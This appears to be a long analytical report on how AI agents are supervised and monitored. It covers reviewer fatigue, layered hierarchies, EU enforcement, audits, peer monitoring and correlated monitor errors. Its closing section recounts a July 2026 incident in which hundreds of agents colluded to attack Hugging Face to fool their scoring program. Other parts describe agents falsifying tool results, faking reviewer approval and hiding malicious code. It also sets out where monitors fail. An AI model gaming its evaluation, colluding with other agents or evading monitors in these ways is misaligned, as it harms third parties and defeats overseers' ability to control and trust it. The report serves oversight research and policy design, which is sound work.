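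Mou and colleagues rely less on an assumed curve. Their system tracks whether the person's recent decisions were correct and sends fewer cases when the person starts making mistakes. It can respond to a bad morning or a recovery after lunch, which a simple count of cases would miss. It outperformed standard methods in three tasks, again with simulated experts. But someone has to find out whether each decision was right. A hospital may learn this from a later biopsy, but an operator that closes a flag as harmless may never learn of the mistake.

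### Measuring fatigue and leaving room for rest

Operators can measure reviewers' recall by planting known cases among the real flags. If 5% of the cases are planted, each reviewer sees about five in a shift, which is too few to judge one person's work that day. With 12 reviewers working each day, the team would see about 1,700 planted cases in a month, enough to compare recall in the first and last hours of a shift.

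*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes tracking how a reviewer's acceptance rate changes with fatigue, re-examining past decisions, and rotating people between tasks or between work with and without AI. Tracking is fairly easy with a shared queue, because flags reach reviewers more or less at random. In the running example, reviewers should confirm about 8% of their cases at any time of day. If the rate falls to 4% in the last two hours of every shift, they are probably missing harmful sessions. This comparison doesn't work if the system sends tired reviewers easier cases.

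All of these measures take reviewers' time, and four reviewers have hardly any to spare. Planting 5% more cases would raise their utilisation from 94% to 99% and the average wait from 19 minutes to two hours. With five reviewers, the wait would rise only from about two minutes to under three. Breaks also reduce the time available. If each person rests for ten minutes every hour, four reviewers do the work of 3.3, less than the 3.77 that the flags require, so the queue keeps growing. Five reviewers with the same breaks would be about 90% utilised, which is busy but manageable.

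## How can oversight be divided among teams, companies, auditors and regulators?

Five reviewers with regular breaks can keep up with the flags in the running example, but someone has to supervise them and decide which findings to act on. In a large company, that person also has a manager. Outside the company, an auditor, several regulators and a client who uses the agents may each hold a different part of the record. Economists have studied layered supervision since at least the 1960s, mostly to explain what limits the size of firms. Their models apply fairly directly to a chain of people or programs that monitors AI systems.

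### Control lost between layers

The *span of control* is the number of subordinates or systems that one supervisor oversees. A narrow span gives supervisors more time for each system, but it puts more layers between the systems and the person in charge. Suppose an organisation runs a million AI systems, and each layer of supervisors passes up 95% of the serious matters that reach it.

| Span | Layers of supervisors | Supervisors | Serious matters that reach the top | Time per subordinate in an eight-hour day |
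|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 111,111 | 74% | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 3 | 10,101 | 86% | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,001 | 90% | 29 seconds |

With a span of 100, the organisation needs less than a tenth of the supervisors and, if each layer still passes on 95% of serious matters, loses fewer of them on the way up. But a supervisor with five minutes per system will probably notice less than one with 48. If each of the three layers passed on only 90%, slightly fewer serious matters would reach the top than with six layers at 95%. The wider span therefore loses fewer only if the reduced attention lowers each layer's rate by less than about five percentage points.

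Companies may not have enough staff for narrow spans anyway. At a span of 10, Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents would need more than 3,300 supervisors for a single shift, which is nearly as many people as the company employs.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that losses between layers limit how large a firm can grow. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every step and there are *n* levels, including the workers at the bottom, the share that survives the whole chain is

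$$A = \alpha^{\,n-1}$$

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the rest of his model. Dividing its profit formula by the number of production workers gives the profit per worker:

$$(P - r)\,\alpha^{\,n-1} - w_0\,\frac{s}{s-\beta}$$

Here *P* is the price of a unit of output, *r* its non-wage cost, *w*₀ a worker's wage, *s* the span and β the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below. Each extra layer shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so a firm that keeps adding layers eventually loses money on every worker.

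Williamson took his evidence for such losses from experiments in which people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. In one, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. He thought that messages would degrade even if everyone in the chain wanted the same thing, and degrade further if they didn't. Orders going down degrade as well as reports going up. Suppose each step passes a message on 95% of the time. If a warning has to climb six layers and the order to stop an agent has to come back down through six, both arrive 54% of the time. With three layers, both arrive 74% of the time.

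Software can copy a log through any number of layers without changing a character, so information in AI monitoring is lost mainly through what each layer filters out. An operator can reduce this loss by keeping the original records and letting senior reviewers open them, or by sending the most severe alerts straight to the top. An alert that passes through one layer instead of six has a 95% chance of arriving.

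Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make a stronger claim than Williamson's. They simulated how the quality of communication changes over time and concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. An organisation is uncontrollable, in their sense, when the person in charge no longer has enough information to work out what has gone wrong. This is a conjecture backed by a simulation, and it is less convincing for AI monitoring when the records are intact and somebody still knows where to look in them.

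### Whether the supervised know when someone is watching

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, disputed that taller hierarchies must limit a firm's size. In their model, the height of the hierarchy sets no limit if employees can't tell when a supervisor is checking them. Loss of control may limit the firm's size if they can tell, probably because employees who know when checks will happen need to work properly only during them.

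Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that the 1978 result needs "brave additional assumptions", and that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, refuted it mathematically. Whoever was right about the size of firms, the advice to make checks unpredictable works only if the agent can't recognise a check. This is harder to ensure when the agent can inspect the software around it.

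People within the hierarchy can also have reasons to hold information back. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) models a firm whose managers know more than the owner about what the firm can do, and profit from that knowledge. The owner can recover some of that profit, but only by paying managers less than the full value of what they add, which makes the firm less efficient. The size of this loss depends partly on the length of the hierarchy. In an AI company, a team whose launch depends on a clean safety record has a similar reason to play down an incident. Better copying of logs wouldn't remove that incentive, but it would make a misleading description easier to catch.

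### Passing up only the hard cases

Supervisors can oversee many more people if those people handle the ordinary work and ask for help only when they are stuck. Luis Garicano analysed this arrangement in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group that can solve rarer ones. That group passes the problems it can't solve to a still smaller group, and so on.

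The number of AI systems one supervisor can oversee depends on how often the systems ask questions and how long each answer takes. A supervisor who needs five minutes per question can answer 96 in an eight-hour day. If each system asks one question every ten days, that supervisor can oversee 960 systems. If better training halves the number of questions, the same person can oversee 1,920.

For safety work, the weak point is that agents decide when to ask for help. The workers in Garicano's model know when they can't solve a problem and have no reason to hide it. An AI agent may wrongly be confident that it has permission to delete a file, or may conceal what it is doing, and in both cases the supervisor receives no question. One supervisor can therefore seem to oversee a very large number of agents successfully because the agents have stopped asking. Operators who rely on agents to ask for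 help still need a separate monitor that doesn't wait for a request.

### Ray's model of monitored teams

An operator can also change how many agents one supervisor oversees, or how those agents are rewarded. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) compares these options using a mathematical model. In it, an owner sets up a team of *n* identical agents. The owner can't observe each agent's effort, only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and pays every agent a fixed amount plus a share *b* of that measure.

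Extra effort costs an agent progressively more, and agents dislike uncertain rewards. Risk aversion sounds odd for software, but Ray suggests that a very low reward might use up an agent's budget and make it shut down. The measure also becomes noisier as the team grows, at an increasing rate. Its variance is *G*(*n*)σ², where σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement and *G*(*n*) rises more and more steeply with team size. For a team of fixed size, the best reward is

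$$b = \frac{q}{1 + r\,c\,G(n)\,\sigma^2}$$

where *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* is now the agents' aversion to risk and *c* is their cost of effort. When output is harder to measure, luck has more influence on the reward, so the owner makes the reward depend less on the measure.

The answer changes if the owner can also choose the size of the team. If *G*(*n*) = *n*² and *rc*σ² is 0.01, the best team has ten agents, and *b* is half the value of output. If the measurement variance then quadruples, an owner who has to keep all ten agents should cut *b* to a fifth of the value of output, while an owner who can change the team should reduce it to five agents and leave *b* at a half. Ray proves that the best reward stays the same whenever *G* is a power function, such as *n*² or *n*³. For the other functions his model allows, the reward changes, but less than it would with a fixed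 team.

Ray then adds a supervising agent that can spend resources to make the measure more accurate. A more efficient supervisor justifies a larger team. When measurement becomes harder, the owner should again shrink the team and also lower the supervisor's performance reward, because a smaller team needs less supervision. If the team's size is fixed, a supervisor is worth hiring at intermediate levels of uncertainty. A fixed mechanical monitor is enough when output is easy to measure, and motivating the supervisor costs too much when output is extremely hard to measure. Ray also finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers.

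These results are theoretical, and Ray lists testing them in real applications as future work. His agents' only flaw is that they may make too little effort; they don't deceive their supervisor or pursue a harmful goal. Operators of current language models also can't usually motivate a deployed agent with a bonus. The advice about team size is more useful, since it suggests giving a supervisor fewer agents when their work is hard to judge. Wide spans look best in the example of a million systems, but that example assumes every layer passes on 95% however many subordinates it has. An operator could reasonably use a wide span for agents that sort invoices and a narrow one for agents that do open-ended research.

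The owner also has to decide which agents to measure together. *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024) studies an owner who divides workers into groups and receives one signal about each group's joint performance. If the owner wants everyone working hard to be the only stable outcome, the best plan always uses all available monitoring capacity.

### What each party can see

A senior reviewer can usually get access to any record inside their own company, but nobody automatically has that right across companies. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from a problem familiar in economics and law, that someone who delegates work often knows less than the person who does it. He argues that the usual remedies, including monitoring, might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. When several companies supply parts of the agent,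 each also knows things the others don't.

| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually lacks | How it can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the organisation using the agent) | The task, its own files, the results of the agent's actions | The model's internals, incidents at other deployers | Withdraw the agent's access |
| Developer of the model | The model, its activations, the prompts and outputs it processes | What happened after the agent acted | Change or suspend the model |
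| Cloud provider | Accounts, computing use, network traffic | The purpose of the work | Disconnect the machines |
| Auditor | Whatever a contract or law opens to it, for a limited time | Activity after the audit | Report its findings |
| Regulator | Documents, incident reports, results of inspections | Most live activity | Order changes, impose fines or order withdrawal from the market |

If a deployer runs an openly available model on its own machines, the developer sees nothing. A cloud provider may have stronger controls than the table suggests. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia launched a safety platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its sandbox.

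Suppose a bank's agent pays a false invoice because someone hid an instruction in the document. The bank knows it has no such supplier but may not know about the instruction. The developer has the instruction in its logs but can't check whether the supplier exists. The cloud provider sees ordinary traffic. An investigator with both the bank's records and the developer's logs could probably explain the payment in an hour.

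Someone also has to be responsible for the agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that its software had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it that authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. The register would make the responsible party easier to find, but it wouldn't cover anyone who doesn't register, and it hasn't yet been tested in practice.

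### How European law divides the work

The EU's AI Act assigns enforcement according to what a company makes. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National market surveillance authorities generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the administration of justice. A 2026 amendment transferred enforcement from the national authorities to the AI Office for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model.

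Two agents that do the same job can therefore have different supervisors. If a model developer sells its own recruitment agent, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent. If a software firm builds a similar agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office needs national authorities for any measure that involves physical coercion on a country's territory.

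Gardhouse and colleagues show that the Act's duties don't match what each party can see. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and must either build in the necessary measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must monitor the system, suspend it when certain risks arise and assign competent people to oversee it. But the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to put complex oversight measures in place, even though it is closest to what the agent does. The provider needs detailed information about the model, but the Act doesn't oblige the model's developer to disclose enough. Companies that make the tools an agent uses often fall outside the Act's main categories, so their duties depend largely on private contracts.

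Much of the oversight also relies on companies assessing themselves. Providers normally decide whether their system counts as high-risk and whether it meets the requirements, and only limited cases need an outside assessment. It's often unclear whether a system is high-risk. Experts who examined 106 uses of AI couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

The authorities have strong powers but few people to use them. They can carry out unannounced inspections, demand documents and datasets, and, under certain conditions, examine source code. The AI Office had about 125 staff in six units in late 2025, and the experts who led the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the Act. METR, which concentrates on the risks from agents built on the most advanced models, has about 30 staff for that work alone. Technical staff at METR earn between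 $200,000 and $340,000, while senior technical roles at the AI Office pay between $52,000 and $109,000.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, authorities will get most of their information before a product reaches the market and from periodic updates afterwards. But an agent's risks can change within a day if its user gives it access to a payment system. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators continuously monitor how agents behave, though regulators don't have enough technical staff to do this.

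California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act impose their main duties on large developers, so regulators don't have to classify every system by its intended use. This makes it easier to tell who has to comply, but the rules may not cover a small company that builds a very capable agent.

### What outside auditors can add

An auditor can find faults that a company's own staff have missed or have a reason to overlook, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. But monitoring systems change quickly, so an audit can miss a temporary fault. The gap they found in the monitoring of Codex traffic may have lasted from May to July. An auditor who visits once a year, at a random time, has about a 25% chance of arriving during a particular three-month gap. A later visit might find traces of the gap, but only if the company kept records of the activity it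 wasn't monitoring. Yearly audits are therefore better suited to things that change slowly, such as whether staff have clear authority to stop an agent, than to software that changes weekly. A company that knows the date of an audit can also prepare for it, which makes the dispute between Williamson and his critics relevant here.

Auditors can also measure a monitor's recall by planting sessions, so they don't have to read clients' confidential records. If an auditor plants 200 harmful sessions and the monitor flags 180, its recall on that kind of behaviour is probably between 85% and 93%. The company mustn't know which sessions the auditor planted, so the auditor has to insert them in a way the monitoring team can't recognise.

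Unless the law requires such access, it depends on the company's cooperation, which limits the auditor's independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick one with a reputation for leniency or define the task narrowly. The small size of the field makes this worse, because an auditor with only three possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. That would weaken the commercial pressure, though auditors and developers would still hire from the same small group of specialists.

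### Reporting incidents

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to the system or model. With agents this link can be hard to establish, because the harm may result from a combination of the model, an external tool and the permissions a user granted. The company that has to report may not hold the records needed to prove the link. In the invoice example, the bank might record the loss as ordinary fraud, and the developer might never learn of it.

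The follow-up to a report also depends on the kind of product. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate the incident, but no specific rule requires it to report its findings. The code of practice sets higher expectations for developers of the most advanced models, and 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The authority must respond to a serious incident with a high-risk system, for example by recalling the system from the market, while the Commission can choose whether to act after a serious incident with a model.

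The route a report takes matters as much as the duty to send it. Suppose a deployer reports to the developer, the developer to a national authority, and that authority to the AI Office. If each recognises and passes on 80% of the serious incidents that reach it, the AI Office hears of only 51% of them all. If the deployer, the developer and an auditor each report directly to the AI Office, and each independently notices 80% of incidents, it hears of more than 99%. In practice they would miss some of the same incidents, so the figure would be lower, though never below 80%. The AI Office would also receive about 240 reports for every 100 incidents and would have to match the duplicates.

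Under the Act, regulators can receive some information without going through the provider. Whistleblowers have legal protection, members of the public can complain to national authorities, and a company that builds on somebody else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. A panel of scientific experts can also alert the AI Office.

Courts may decide what counts as adequate monitoring. Blycha and colleagues report that the State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. California alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the monitoring needed to protect the public, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. A judgment could give other companies a clearer standard, but lawsuits are slow and begin after the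 harm has occurred.

### One authority or several

Dividing oversight can duplicate work, which is more useful when the monitors make different mistakes. In the running example, one cascade catches 85.5 of the 100 harmful sessions each day for about $6,300. If the developer and the deployer each run such a cascade on all 10 million sessions, and their misses are statistically independent, together they catch about 98. The second cascade then finds about 12 more harmful sessions at roughly $510 each. If both cascades use the same model with similar instructions, they may miss nearly the same sessions, in which case the second finds very few more for its $6,300.

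They could instead split the traffic so that each session is read only once. But if each assumes that the other is watching a particular 5% of sessions, no one reads those sessions, and the daily catch falls to about 81. This gap can last a long time because each company's own figures look normal.

One authority makes such gaps less likely and can combine evidence that no single company has. If a fault in one model causes one strange payment at each of twenty banks, no bank sees more than its own, but an authority that receives all the reports can see all twenty. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that dealing with problems that arise between agents requires this kind of information, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report. Specialists are also scarce, so one well-staffed office may be able to do more than 27 national ones competing to hire the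 same people.

If a single authority misjudges a risk, no other body has the power or the records to correct it, and a company has to persuade only one office to be lenient. A single authority also knows less about local conditions. For example, a national bank supervisor is more likely than a general AI office to know that an unusual payment pattern is normal at the end of the tax year. Sending every case to one place would also recreate the many layers that weaken reports on their way up. Several authorities could keep their separate powers and still share one database of incidents.

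### The example of euro-area banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities have shared the supervision of euro area banks since November 2014. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks, more than 100 groups that hold over 80% of the area's banking assets. National authorities supervise around 2,000 smaller banks. A bank normally counts as large if it has more than €30 billion in assets, but it can also qualify through its importance to a country's economy or its cross-border business.

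The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team of its own staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates, so people with local knowledge work with people who can compare the bank with others. The ECB also sets common standards for supervising smaller banks, and it can take over supervising any of them if it considers this necessary. Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through annual fees.

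AI regulators could copy much of this. A central office could supervise the few developers of the most advanced models, national authorities could supervise the many companies that use them, and joint teams could investigate cases that involve both. The central office could take over a case if a small deployer's agent turned out to be unusually dangerous. Fees from developers could pay for staff that the AI Office currently can't afford.

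The banking system has also had serious gaps. The ECB directly supervised ABLV, a Latvian bank, but national authorities were still responsible for checking for money laundering. In February 2018 the United States Treasury accused the bank of large-scale money laundering, depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared it failing or likely to fail. The EU has since created a separate anti-money-laundering authority, which is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms directly from 2028.

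A developer's size is also a poorer guide to the danger of its agents than a bank's assets are to the damage its failure could do. A small firm can rent an advanced model and give it access to thousands of clients' accounts in an afternoon. If an AI authority divided the work by size alone, it would probably assign some of the most dangerous agents to the offices with the fewest specialists. The authority would therefore also have to consider what an agent can do and which systems it can reach.

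## Can AI systems be overseen without a central monitor?

Even the joint teams that supervise euro-area banks have a centre, because the ECB can take over the supervision of any bank. Without a centre, agents would have to check each other, or many separate monitors would have to share what they find. No single failure would then leave every agent unmonitored. Several monitors should also make fewer mistakes than one, but only if they make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

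### Agents that check their peers

In peer monitoring, other agents read an agent's work and approve it or raise an alarm. If one peer reads each of the 10 million daily sessions in the running example, the system sends 10 million records a day, as many as it would send to a central monitor. At the earlier price of one cent per reading by a strong model, this costs $100,000 a day, and each additional reader per session adds another $100,000.

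Ensuring that reviewers can be trusted is harder, because a reviewing agent might cover for the agent it reviews. Suppose a share *q* of all agents would do so, and the operator picks *k* reviewers at random for each session. The chance that every reviewer covers for the agent is *q*ᵏ. With three reviewers, that chance is 0.1% if 10% of agents are untrustworthy, but 73% if 90% are. Peer monitoring can therefore contain a few untrustworthy agents, but it can't contain the problem once most agents are untrustworthy.

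The operator also needs proof that a review took place, because some of the coding agents in Zhang's study falsely claimed to have a reviewer's approval. The reviewer should send its verdict directly to the system that carries out the action, not through the agent under review.

### Local monitors that exchange alerts

Each organisation can instead run its own monitor and send the others a short alert when it finds something. In a group of twenty banks, each alert takes 19 messages, one to each of the other banks. Larger networks can use *gossip*, in which every monitor that has an alert passes it to another chosen at random in each round. The number of monitors with the alert roughly doubles each round at first, and the alert reaches every monitor in a network of 1,000 in about 17 rounds.

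Monitors that exchange alerts can use evidence that would be too weak for any one of them to act on alone. Suppose an odd payment pattern appears at each of the twenty banks on 5% of ordinary days, which is too often for any bank to investigate it every time. If the banks' false alarms are independent, five or more banks will see the pattern on the same day by chance only about once in 390 days, so a day with five alerts is worth investigating. But the false alarms may not be independent. For example, a software update that reaches every bank on the same morning could set off all twenty monitors.

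The banks also have to trust each other's reports. A bank could send false alerts about a competitor's agent, or choose not to report its own agent's misbehavior. Signed alerts would show who sent a false one, but they wouldn't show that a bank had withheld one.

### Agreement when some monitors are faulty

Sometimes the monitors have to agree on a single action, such as pausing an agent. A faulty or hijacked monitor may tell its colleagues different things. In 1980 the computer scientists Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that, without signatures, *n* nodes can guarantee agreement despite *f* arbitrarily faulty ones only if

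$$n \geq 3f + 1$$

Tolerating one faulty monitor therefore takes four monitors. Suppose there are only three, and monitor A tells B to pause the agent but tells C to let it continue. When B and C tell each other what A said, C has "continue" from A and a report from B that A said "pause". C would have received the same messages if A had been honest and B had lied about A's instruction. C can't tell the two cases apart, so no rule gives the right result in both.

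A fourth monitor, D, solves this. B, C and D each tell the other two what A said, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If A is faulty, the other three still have the same three versions and reach the same decision. If B is faulty, C and D each have two true versions and one false one, so both follow what A said.

With the textbook method, one announcement among four monitors takes nine messages. Tolerating two faulty monitors takes seven monitors and 156 messages per announcement. Digital signatures make agreement easier, because C could then show B the "continue" message with A's signature on it. If messages also arrive on time, the honest monitors can agree on what another monitor announced, no matter how many others are faulty. But a majority vote is only sure to reflect the honest monitors' judgement if they outnumber the faulty ones.

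The theorem guarantees that the honest monitors make the same decision, but that decision may be wrong. For example, four monitors built on the same model may all overlook the same attack and let it through.

### Agent identifiers and shared logs

All these arrangements work better if the monitors can tell which agent did what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024), which Kolt cites, assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to provide this information. Chan and colleagues' later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), covers a wider set of shared systems, external to the agents, for tracing actions to those responsible, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) treats agent registration as a foundation of a secure network in which agents from different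 developers work together.

An agent identifier is somewhat like a number plate. It accompanies the agent's requests and links them to whoever runs the agent, so a shop that receives a suspicious order knows whom to contact. This requires an issuer that everyone trusts and a signature that other agents can't copy. An identifier doesn't show that an agent is safe, and it covers only those who sign up, as does the legal register that Blycha and colleagues propose.

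An activity log records what each agent did and when. A basic entry, with the agent's identifier, the time, the tool and the recipient, might take 200 bytes. At that size, a log of the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor examined in August would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Such a log is therefore small enough for the participants to share even when they can't share full transcripts.

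To protect the log from later changes, each entry can include a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its contents no longer match the hash stored in the next one. But a hash can't show that an entry was true when it was written, so the agent should not control the software that writes the log. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). All the cases they found were small tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different records.

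### Are three monitors safer than one?

In the running example, one monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose three such monitors read every session and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them flag a harmful session is

$$r^3 + 3r^2(1-r) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

so a majority vote raises recall from 90% to 97.2%. The operator can also choose a different voting rule.

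| Rule | Harmful sessions flagged per day | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 90 | 99,999 |
| Any one of three | 99.9 | 297,000 |
| At least two of three | 97.2 | 2,980 |
| All three | 72.9 | 10 |

The majority vote removes 97% of the false flags, which is worth more to the operator than the seven extra harmful sessions it catches. But if the three monitors make identical errors, every voting rule catches the same 90 harmful sessions and raises the same 99,999 false flags as one monitor, while using three times as much computing.

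Shared errors cause a different problem in a cascade, where the second tier mainly serves to dismiss the first tier's false flags. The earlier calculation assumed that the second tier wrongly confirms 1% of them, leaving 1,086 flags a day for reviewers. If it misjudges many of the same harmless sessions and confirms 20%, reviewers get about 20,000 false flags a day and the same 85.5 real ones. The operator then needs about 209 reviewers a day instead of 11 or 12, and only one flag in 235 is real. The 20% is an assumption, but Anthropic's coding monitor, which uses the same model for both stages, confirmed nearly 5%.

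### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar errors even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

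*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, those with higher scores made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

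These models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. To show how much evidence *n* judges provide, the researchers use the effective number of independent judges:

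$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For these three judges, *n*_eff is 1.41. Adding more judges with similar errors helps less and less, because *n*_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could have counted as more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on even one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

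Voting can do worse than the best single model. On another of Kohli's datasets, the panel scored 78% and its best member 84%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but models that had chosen the same wrong answer often outvoted it. Kohli found that cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

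These studies tested judgements about text, not agents' transcripts, so their correlations may not carry over to monitoring. The running example can still show what such correlations would do. If the three monitors give the same answer on a share ρ of sessions and decide independently on the rest, their errors have a correlation of ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Harmful sessions flagged by majority vote | False flags per day |
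|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 2,980 |
| 0.21 | 95.7 | 23,400 |
| 0.56 | 93.2 | 57,300 |
| 1 | 90 | 99,999 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the vote still catches three more harmful sessions than one monitor would, but removes less than half of the false flags. The lower correlation, 0.21, comes from Hossain and colleagues' main panel, in which five small open models each judged under two sets of instructions. Even that modest correlation produces almost eight times as many false flags as independent monitors would.

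### Choosing monitors that differ

Buying monitors from different companies may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as among three of Google's Gemini models. Rewording the instructions made no clear difference either. Pairing a strong model with a small open one brought the correlation down to 0.07.

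However, weaker monitors vote less accurately. On the main test, the three strongest models were 93.3% accurate by majority vote, while a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was 91.5% accurate, despite having far more independent evidence. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the strong models were less accurate than on the main test, and the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%. The strong models' majority vote on that dataset was also less accurate than their individual average of 71%.

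An operator can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap before adding the second. Suppose it plants 200 harmful sessions and each monitor misses 20. If their errors were independent, about two sessions would get past both. If 15 get past both, the second monitor catches only five that the first misses. The same test works for monitors of different kinds, such as the probe and the text classifier that Anthropic combined.

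Similarity also affects how a monitor judges an agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model grades another without an answer key, it marks wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. In Goel and colleagues' tests, one Qwen model estimated a smaller Qwen model's accuracy at 71% and a Llama model's at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges in that study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. An agent and a monitor built on related models may therefore fail to recognize the same harms, though neither study tested this on misconduct.

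### The July 2026 incident

The Hugging Face attack shows how much agents can interact. OpenAI had given each agent its own cybersecurity task and meant it to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, and about 700 later joined the attack. That is an average of about 58 per agent, in transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens.

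Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked.

The agents divided the work among themselves, so a single transcript would show only part of it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR's investigators examined, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. A monitor that judged such an agent by its own task might record only a failed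 test. To reconstruct the events, the investigators had to work out which agents had written and read the messages.

A much simpler check, counting how many agents were writing to the same place, might have exposed the problem sooner. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, but within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000. The count would have been enough to raise an alarm without anyone reading a transcript, though someone would have had to collect the counts in one place.

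OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitors on these tests, so the incident doesn't prove that monitoring each agent separately would have failed. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI's replay suggests that its current monitors would have caught the attack in time. But if a monitor had raised one alert for each of the 700 attackers, reviewers would have needed about 58 hours to read them at five minutes each. A shared log could have grouped the alerts into a single case.

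Peer monitoring would probably have worked badly. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Three reviewers picked at random from that group would all have been attackers at least 73% of the time. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so reviewers from outside the board would have been a better choice, at least until they found the board too.

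The investigation also had the problem of similar monitors. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that even the first account might be too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no specific lie in the reviewers' work but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

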